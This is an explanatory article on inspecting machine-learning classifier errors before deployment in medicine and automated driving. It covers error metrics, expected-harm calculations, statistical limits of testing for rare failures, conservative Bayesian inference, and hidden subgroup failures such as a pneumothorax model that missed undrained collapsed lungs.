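# Inspecting classifier errors before deployment in safety-critical applications

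## What counts as an error, and why some applications cannot absorb it

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an X-ray "fracture" or "no fracture", or a patch of a camera image "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "road". To build a classifier with machine learning, developers collect examples that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters until its outputs agree with most of the labels. The developers then measure how often the program is wrong on other examples. In error inspection, people look at individual wrong outputs, or search for new ones, to find out which cases the classifier fails on, why it fails, and what would follow if it failed in use. This matters most in safety-critical applications, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone.

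The examples that shape the classifier are its training set, and the examples that developers hold back for measurement are its test set. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, set out the usual mathematics. A loss function L puts a number on the gap between the classifier's output h(x) for an input x and the label y. Training looks for the h with the smallest average loss over the m training examples:

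(1/m) × Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The simplest loss function assigns 1 to a wrong output and 0 to a right one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. This loss counts all wrong outputs equally, however much harm they would do. Varshney and Alemzadeh object that standard loss functions measure a distance between predicted and true values, while safety depends on things like loss of life.

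On this account, an error is a disagreement with a label, which is a more limited definition than it may seem. Testers of conventional car software can compare its behaviour with a written specification. Nobody has a complete specification for "pedestrian", and Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a training set cannot replace one. A training set is finite and may not represent the inputs the car will meet. Even a representative set can contain very few dangerous cases, because those are often rare. A test set has the same limits, so the error count depends on which examples someone collected.

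### Counting errors

In a hypothetical example, a classifier reads hip X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a fracture. A confusion matrix tabulates the classifier's outputs against the patients' true conditions.

| | Fracture present | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a fracture | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Classifier reports none | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

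The classifier catches 90 of the 100 fractures, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 855 of the 900 healthy hips, so its specificity is 95%. Its accuracy is 945 out of 1,000, or 94.5%. Prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, is 10%, and at that rate two in three alarms are correct.

Prevalence matters more than people often expect. If the same classifier screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a fracture, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in six is real. A program that always answered "no fracture" would find no fractures but would still be more accurate in this group than the classifier, at 99%.

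Most classifiers produce a score, and a person picks the threshold, or operating point, above which the score counts as a positive. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold in the original group of 1,000, and the classifier now catches 97 fractures but also raises 180 false alarms. Sensitivity rises to 97%, specificity falls to 80%, and accuracy drops to 81.7%. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fracture case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores have no relation to fractures, and an AUC of 1 means a perfect ordering. AUC is therefore convenient for comparing models, but rather unhelpful for predicting which mistakes a hospital will see at its chosen threshold.

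### From a wrong output to an injury

A wrong output harms nobody until a person or a machine acts on it, as when a doctor sends a patient home or a control system leaves the brakes off. Someone may notice the mistake in time to reverse it. If not, the result can range from a wasted hour to a death.

These steps fit into one expression. For each type of error i, let fᵢ be its frequency per case, uᵢ the chance that it goes uncaught until too late, and sᵢ the severity of the harm in that event. The expected harm per case is

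H = Σᵢ fᵢ × uᵢ × sᵢ

The definition of an error type includes the action taken on the classifier's output. Missing a fracture when the software only sorts a radiologist's queue is a different type of error from missing one when the software decides which patients go home.

In the hospital example, again with invented figures, suppose a missed fracture has a severity of 100 and an unnecessary work-up a severity of 2, and that half of missed fractures and one in five false alarms go uncaught. At the original operating point, expected harm is 0.010 × 0.5 × 100 for missed fractures plus 0.045 × 0.2 × 2 for false alarms, or 0.518. At the lower threshold, it is 0.150 plus 0.072, or 0.222. Lowering the threshold therefore cuts expected harm by more than half, even though accuracy falls by almost 13 points. This result depends on the severities. If a false alarm has a severity of 20, perhaps because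 it leads to a needless operation, expected harm is 0.68 at the original threshold and 0.87 at the lower one, so the original is safer.

Safety engineers have long used similar calculations. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). It grades each hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (roughly how likely the driver is to avert the harm). Hospitals use a similar method, failure modes and effects analysis, to list what could go wrong in a process and decide what to fix first. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) describe its "risk priority number", which combines rankings for severity, occurrence and detection. They warn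 against reading the number as a measure of safety, because the rankings are subjective and are meant for putting risks in order.

The chance that an error goes uncaught is probably the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. A doctor who also reads the X-ray is a safeguard only to the extent that they examine it carefully, and Liu and colleagues list automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output, among the factors that widen the gap between test results and practice. A second classifier may also miss the first one's errors. Two classifiers that each err on 5% of cases will both err on only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but on the full 5% if they err on the same cases, in which case the second adds no protection. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, use the term "double fault" for the share of cases that both get wrong.

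Khokhar and colleagues propose letting the classifier decline to answer. The surrounding system can then consult another source. For example, if the classifier in a car has low confidence about a road sign, the car can check its GPS data or alert the driver. In their experiments, this turned many misclassifications into rejections but did not add many correct answers. The method works only if the classifier has low confidence when it is wrong, and they note that some neural networks report high confidence on inputs far from anything in their training data. Rejections also have a drawback, because a classifier that always declines makes no errors but is useless.

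A sum over error types leaves out any type that nobody has thought of, which is a large part of the reason for inspecting errors. Varshney and Alemzadeh distinguish risk, where the odds are known and one can calculate an expected loss, from epistemic uncertainty, where the odds are unknown for lack of information. They define safety as the reduction of both.

### A film, a fracture and a pedestrian

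A viewer who gets a mistaken film recommendation scrolls past it or spends an evening on a film they don't enjoy. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a harm only when its severity passes some threshold, and they place media recommendation below that threshold. They add that developers of such products can measure average performance over millions or billions of clicks. An average is a sensible guide here because the errors are small and easy to reverse, and later good suggestions make up for a bad one.

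When a classifier misses a hip fracture, reading the next patient's X-ray correctly does nothing for the patient who went home with a broken hip. A radiologist may still catch the error when rereading the image the next morning, or the patient may come back in pain, but every hour of delay harms the patient.

When a car's software fails to detect a pedestrian, there is almost no slack to absorb the error. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that manual review suits decisions that can wait. On a scale of milliseconds, the only safeguards left are ones that stop the machine, like the dead man's switch on a train. Controllability also loses its usual meaning, because no driver is there to take over. Even stopping can cause problems, and Koopman and Widen mention robotaxis that halted to avoid a crash and then blocked emergency vehicles. Since u is near 1 and s is at its maximum, frequency is the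 only factor developers can still reduce.

### Single errors and failure modes

Liu and colleagues define an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output. They also count a correct output as an error if it rests on plainly faulty grounds, such as a skin cancer diagnosis that depends on a surgeon's ink marks near the lesion, because the same grounds will produce wrong answers later. They define a failure mode as a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions. A single missed fracture may be an accident caused by a blurred image, but a classifier that misses fractures whenever the image shows a metal implant has a failure mode, which puts later patients with implants at risk too.

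Ten missed fractures scattered at random and ten missed fractures in patients with implants give the same confusion matrix and, if severity is equal, the same expected harm. But the scattered errors will be spread thinly over all patients, while the implant errors will be concentrated in any clinic that treats many people with implants. Averages can hide such subgroups entirely. People can guard against errors that occur under a condition they can name. In this case, the clinic can send every image with an implant to a human reader.

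Humans and classifiers fail in different ways. Liu and colleagues attribute 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception: missing a faint finding, searching the image incompletely, or stopping after finding one abnormality. Software does not stop searching early, but it may miss something that any trainee would see. A human and a classifier with identical scores can therefore leave different patients untreated, and a hospital that designed its double-checks around human lapses may have none that catch the classifier's errors.

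### Two meanings of robustness

Robustness means keeping performance acceptable when inputs differ from the training and test data. Natural robustness concerns unintended differences, known as distribution shift. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* gives the example of a model for detecting lymphoma in dogs that is trained on cell samples from a referral centre and then used in rural practices, where the equipment, staff and prevalence of disease are different. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error. In images, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice.

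Errors from ordinary inputs and errors from attacks differ in the frequency term of the harm sum. One can estimate by sampling how often fog or an old scanner occurs. How often an attack occurs depends, as Khokhar and colleagues observe, on the attacker's goals and knowledge and on which parts of the system are exposed. A weakness that ordinary inputs would trigger once in ten million cases can cause frequent errors once someone finds a reason to exploit it.

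*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* treats the distinction between average-case and worst-case robustness as separate from the one between natural and adversarial robustness. This seems right, because a hospital with one bad scanner cares about performance under the worst natural condition, not the average over all scanners. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* found eight concepts of robustness, including robustness to missing data and to wrong labels. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless it specifies what the model is robust against.

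### Two standards for release

One reasonable standard is that such a system is good enough to use if it does no worse than the person or system it replaces. In automated driving this is called "positive risk balance", which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains as a lower risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that the reduction need only hold on average.

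The other reasonable standard is that the system should have no intolerable failure mode, however good its overall results. Medicine has long classed some events, such as surgery on the wrong limb, as so severe that they should never happen, and Liu and colleagues want auditors to list the equivalent events for each piece of software. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, takes a similar approach. According to Koopman and Widen, it looks for a specific defect behind a pattern of losses and has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety.

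A system can pass the comparative standard and fail the failure-mode standard. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths while doubling deaths among pedestrians. For example, if 100 people a year die with human drivers, 20 of them pedestrians, the automated cars would reduce the total to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. The cars would have moved the danger onto people who never chose to ride in them, presumably because of some recurring fault in how they handle pedestrians.

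It is hard to say whether anyone should refuse such cars, because refusal spares 20 pedestrians but leads to 70 other deaths. Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers make every kind of mistake they hold against robotaxis, so a rule against all failure modes would also bar people from driving. They reply that society already holds drivers to constraints that apply however favourable the overall total is. They think most people would still see a car that rolled through stop signs as unreasonably dangerous, even if a study showed fewer collisions overall. This is a good argument about what the public will accept, but it does not settle how many deaths elsewhere a constraint is worth.

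Regulators have mostly declined to choose between aggregate statistics and behaviour in single events. According to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver and manufacturers to show that the systems pose no unreasonable risk. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, call this a "false choice". Waymo's twelve release criteria include a comparison of predicted collision rates with a human benchmark, and separate assessments for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users and for situations with a high potential for injury. No criterion formally outranks the others, although the researchers say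 that a single event has blocked a deployment before. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how Waymo would rule on the imaginary cars above.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) takes a stricter approach that puts the failure-mode standard first. A system that breaks a prescribed rule fails at once, without any weighing of its risks against its benefits. Someone still has to write the rules, and practitioners do not seem to have agreed on them. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several automated-driving companies, described the criteria for "safe enough" as unclear, and none reported a solution that works in general.

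## What a test score can prove about rare failures

Accuracy is an average in which each kind of case counts in proportion to how common it is in the test set. Suppose the cases fall into subgroups, which are sets of cases that share a describable feature, such as X-rays of patients with metal implants. If subgroup i has a share πᵢ of the test set and the classifier's error rate on it is eᵢ, then

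accuracy = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ × eᵢ

A tiny subgroup hardly affects this sum, even if the classifier does terribly on it. In the invented example below, one subgroup makes up 1% of cases. An error there causes 100 units of harm, and an error anywhere else causes 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the subgroup | 50% | 1.6% |
| Error rate elsewhere | 1% | 1.6% |
| Accuracy | 98.51% | 98.40% |
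| Expected harm per case | 0.510 | 0.032 |

Model A has the higher accuracy but does about 16 times the expected harm. Its harm comes almost entirely from the subgroup, which contributes 0.01 × 0.5 × 100, or 0.5. In general, a classifier with an overall error rate of E could be wrong on every case in a subgroup whose share of cases is E or less, so a classifier with 98.51% accuracy could be wrong on every case in a subgroup that makes up 1.49% of cases.

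A bigger test set of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of A's 98.51% accuracy. On 10,000 random cases, A makes about 149 errors and B about 160, a difference that chance could easily reverse. Twenty cases from the subgroup would be enough to tell the models apart, because A would get about ten wrong and B would probably get none wrong. But someone first has to think of the subgroup and record which cases belong to it. Subgroup failures like A's also occur in real test sets.

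### What a clean test proves

The best result a classifier can get is no failures at all. Suppose it fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate that a clean test rules out, set this chance to 5% and solve for n:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Equivalently, if n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

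| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 11 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 9.5 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

The 95% means that a classifier with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean test. It is not the probability that this classifier is safe, which also depends on what people knew about it before the test.

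These numbers are minimums because they assume no failures. One failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. Even a classifier whose true failure rate is a tenth of the target rate p has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/p tests.

The rule also applies to subgroups. To show that a classifier fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients with implants, a hospital needs 3,000 such patients. If they make up 1% of all patients, a random test set has to contain 300,000 people. The hospital can use a smaller test set if it collects implant cases on purpose or uses importance sampling, which oversamples dangerous cases and then corrects for the oversampling.

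### Driving to safety

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns automated cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

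Cars that are only as safe as human drivers will probably kill someone within that distance, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles of testing imperfect cars would need. They did the same for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
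| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is better than the benchmark, if it is truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes so many miles because it requires observing about 96 deaths. The mileage in the final row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars are only 5% better than human drivers, the required distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. The human benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched the drivers of one decade might be less safe than those of the next.

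Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other evidence, such as simulation and pilot studies. The number of years they estimate depends on the size of the fleet. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months and 11 billion in about 17 years. But a fleet that large would probably be carrying passengers already, so the evidence would come too late to justify its release.

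Inferring fewer deaths from fewer crashes, as the table might tempt a reader to do, requires assuming that the two stay in roughly the same proportion as under human drivers. This seems doubtful for a machine with failure modes of its own. It might avoid thousands of minor collisions and still occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian when driving at speed.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in passenger aircraft to occur less than once in a billion hours. Two papers from 1993 argue that testing could not establish such a low rate for complex software.

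In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to observe a rare failure in testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once every ten billion hours. To see even one failure, engineers would expect to run a single copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

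Programmers normally fix bugs as they test software, so Butler and Finelli also consider repair. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that programmers have already found and fixed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. If the trend continued, each bug would be rarer than the one before and take longer to find. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

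Redundancy does not avoid the testing problem, because separately written programs may not fail independently. If three programs each failed independently once in a million inputs, a majority vote among them would be wrong only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by the next more likely. Engineers could try to measure how often versions fail together, but showing that this rate is low enough would take the same impossible amount of testing.

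In Littlewood and Strigini's model, an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. Such an observer therefore needs to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on another billion. A tester who has only 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million must already more or less believe, before testing, that the program will run that long without failing.

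A computer can process archived images far faster than a clinic produces them, which can shorten the testing of classifiers. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their reliability target drops to 1.3 years. But they add that the tester also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million for a medical classifier would take three million scans with trustworthy labels, and labels are sometimes wrong.

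In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier paper and make a similar point about simulation. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output was correct. They also complain that others credit them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Their position is compatible with that of Ashmore (2014), who argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

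Engineers can also design the surrounding system to tolerate less reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability.

### What breaks the bound

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the classifier will handle in use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a program's reliability is specific to one environment, and that nobody knew how to use a figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another. Under distribution shift, the failure rate can be far higher than the bound. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure do not rule out that a classifier always fails on a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of cases, because a random sample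 of that size has a 5% chance of containing none of them. In a clinic where the same subgroup makes up 5% of patients, the failure rate would be 5%, which is 50 times the bound.

The rule of three requires random sampling, which also excludes much ordinary testing in the car industry, where engineers choose the scenarios. Nobody can apply the rule to a car that passes 3,000 hand-picked scenarios without knowing how those scenarios relate to random moments of driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) discusses this problem, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) concerns the related question of how faithful the data from operation are.

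The cases must also be independent. Suppose a test set has 3,000 images, ten from each of 300 patients. If the classifier tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the test amounts to 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The problem is worse with video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model such dependence with two unknowns, the chance that a run fails and the chance that it fails given that the previous one failed. An assessor then needs some view about both.

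The easiest mistake to make is using one test set repeatedly. If twenty candidate models each fail on slightly more than 1 case in 1,000, all on unrelated inputs, each has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test cases without an error. The chance that at least one does so is 64%, and the team will naturally pick that one, even though its clean result is evidence of luck as much as of quality.

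Fixing failures and then rerunning the same test has a similar effect. The developers know which cases they need to get right, so a clean rerun provides little evidence about other cases. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long period without failures. A team that wants to keep using the rule of three therefore needs new cases for each test, or a test set that it has held back and uses only once.

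### Checking many subgroups

Checking many subgroups for hidden failures can produce false alarms. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5% in each of 100 subgroups, and an auditor has 50 test cases from each. The expected number of errors per subgroup is 2.5, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one subgroup will show seven or more. The auditor would then see an error rate of 14% or higher in that subgroup and could mistake chance for a real failure mode.

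Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. If there are no real differences and an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 100 subgroups, the auditor would flag only results with less than a 0.05% chance of arising by luck. In the example, that threshold is ten errors out of 50.

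In safety work, that correction can do more harm than the problem it solves. The auditor would usually miss a subgroup with a true error rate of 15%, three times the average, because it would reach ten errors only about one time in five. Since a missed failure mode may lead to deaths and a false alarm only leads to some extra checking, it makes more sense to treat uncorrected results as leads and test each one on new cases. In 200 new cases from the suspect subgroup, the auditor would expect about 10 errors if the original result was luck and about 30 if the error rate is really 15%.

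Proving that all the subgroups are safe takes many more test cases than finding one that is not. For 100 subgroups, the multiplier in the rule of three rises from 3 to 7.6, since the 5% risk of a wrong conclusion has to cover all of them. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in every subgroup then takes 7,600 cases without a failure from each, or 760,000 in total. Most of that total comes from the number of subgroups, which grows quickly when features combine. Ten yes-or-no features, such as "over 65" or "has an implant", define 1,024 combinations. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten of each, and ten results without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

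### Equal scores, different models

Two models can also have the same accuracy on every subgroup anyone has checked and still fail on different inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training many copies of a model on the same data with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, and they scored almost the same on ordinary test data.

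D'Amour and colleagues then ran stress tests, which changed the inputs in a specific way or looked at particular groups of cases. The copies' scores spread much further apart. For models that classify everyday photographs, the stress tests included pixelated and otherwise degraded pictures. For a model that detects diabetic eye disease, they used photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. They also compared the performance of models for skin conditions across skin types, and found similar instability in language models and in predictions from health records.

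A training procedure is called "underspecified" when it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. For example, every cancer in a set of skin images might have both an irregular border and a surgeon's ink mark beside it. A model that relies on the border and a model that relies on the ink will then get identical scores. The ink is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in these data but has no stable connection with the disease. Only images that have one feature without the other can distinguish the two models, and the test set contains none. The random seed may determine which model the developers get.

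These experiments show that differences exist, but not how often they would matter in a clinic, because the researchers chose the stress tests. Test evidence used in a release decision therefore applies only to the trained model tested. Developers who retrain with the same data and code and get the same accuracy cannot assume that the new model has the same failures as the old one.

### Starting with prior evidence

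Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no evidence about an automated car from before its first mile, but developers have design reviews, simulations and backup systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to include this evidence in the calculation, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a prior probability to every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as results come in. With few or no failures to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can really justify. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a lower limit on the failure rate and the probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, which is a failure rate well below the one the assessor wants to prove. No car could beat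 the lower limit, because tyres burst and engines fail. Many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

If the car drives n miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly on the goal and the rest just above p, the death rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The assessor's confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then

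C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting C to 95% and solving gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of that rate, then calculated the miles for θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9. The other rows use the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal (θ) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
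| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor whose prior confidence is 50% needs almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. One who starts at 90% needs a quarter of that, and one who starts at 95% needs no driving. The mathematics is sound, but the reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior. Lowering prior confidence from 90% to 80%, a difference few people could defend, doubles the miles needed.

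Much therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it need not use machine learning. This is a reasonable basis for hardware faults and errors the car can detect. It is less convincing for a missed pedestrian, because nothing will trigger the subsystem unless it has its own way of detecting people.

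A developer's record is another possible basis for claiming that failures are rare. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a developer would need eight earlier systems that all met the goal. The goal here is about one death in 9 billion miles, and nobody could have confirmed that even one of those systems met it. Strigini (2025) also gives reason to distrust expert analysis at this level, saying in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

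An assessor with only these prior beliefs can never claim a death rate better than the goal, however far the car drives. Deaths also make the claim much harder to support. To show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, an assessor who started with 90% prior confidence would need 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in Kalra and Paddock's analysis. Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant and that each mile is independent of the others. Zhao and colleagues call this an acceptable approximation in many situations but admit that it may not hold. A researcher who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem concedes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list, that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and still depend heavily on prior confidence.

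Software updates make reliability harder to demonstrate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software that the claim covers. Zhao and colleagues relax this by asking how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would take about ten months to drive even the 19 million miles, and developers typically update the software during road testing.

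## Subgroup failures found by re-examining test sets

Model A was invented, but researchers have found real classifiers with similar failures by re-examining existing test sets. They sort the cases into smaller groups and score the classifier on each one. Most of this work concerns medical images, where one label often covers several different things. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, both deep in the lung and near its edge. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call the problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A class contains unlabelled subgroups, and the classifier does much worse on some of them than its average suggests. They expected to find this in subgroups that are rare, have unreliable labels, show only subtle signs of disease, or lack a feature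 that the classifier uses as a shortcut.

They first demonstrated the effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 photographs in which each of 20 broad classes consists of five narrower ones. They trained a network on only the broad labels, then measured its accuracy on each narrow class. Accuracy on the worst narrow class could be more than 30 points lower than on its broad class. Shuffling the narrow labels at random reduced the variance between groups by two-thirds, so chance cannot explain most of it. When they removed three-quarters of the dolphins from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Similarly, giving a quarter of the mountain pictures random labels lowered accuracy on mountains by 17 points and on their broad class by 5.

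### Labelling, error review and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three methods of finding such subgroups in a test set. In schema completion, someone who knows the disease lists the subgroups in advance, and specialists label every test case accordingly. This gives a score for each listed subgroup, and a professional body could standardise the list so that developers report comparable results. But the method misses any subgroup the list's author did not think of, and a new treatment or disease can make the list outdated. Labelling every possible subgroup is also too expensive or impossible.

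Error auditing starts from the classifier's outputs. A specialist compares right and wrong answers to find types of cases that appear more often among the wrong ones. This takes less work because the specialist only has to label subgroups that look suspicious, and it can reveal failures that nobody predicted. But it depends heavily on what the specialist notices. A rare subgroup is easy to overlook even if the classifier gets every case in it wrong, because a few errors among many results look like chance.

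The third method, algorithmic measurement, uses software to cluster similar images and compare error rates between clusters. Nobody has to spot the pattern first, but a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster with a high error rate have in common. The software can only separate cases that differ in the numerical features it uses. If those features come from the classifier itself, and the classifier does not distinguish between two kinds of patient, clustering probably won't either.

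### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The best-known result came from an error audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who examined a network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's false negatives for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall) noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube doctors often insert to let the air out. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains so that the team could score cases with and without them separately.

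The network's AUC for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. This means it scored a collapsed lung below a lung that wasn't collapsed about 6% of the time if the patient with the collapsed lung had a drain, and about 23% of the time if not. When a drain was present, 90% of the network's pneumothorax detections were correct, compared with 60% when there was no drain.

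A chest drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the collapsed lung, so these patients are at almost no risk from it. An untreated pneumothorax can kill. The network therefore did best on the patients who needed it least, and its average score mostly reflected those patients, because 80% of the positive cases in the test set had drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a regulator could easily approve such a model on its overall score, since the test images reflect the patients whom hospitals X-ray.

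The published figures are not quite consistent. If all three AUCs used the same negative cases, the overall AUC would be the average of the other two, weighted by the number of positive cases in each group. With drains in 80% of the positive cases, that average would be 0.91. An overall AUC of 0.87 would imply a share closer to 60%. The groups may have had different negative cases. This affects how much of the difference between groups was hidden by the overall AUC, but it does not change the gap between 0.94 and 0.77.

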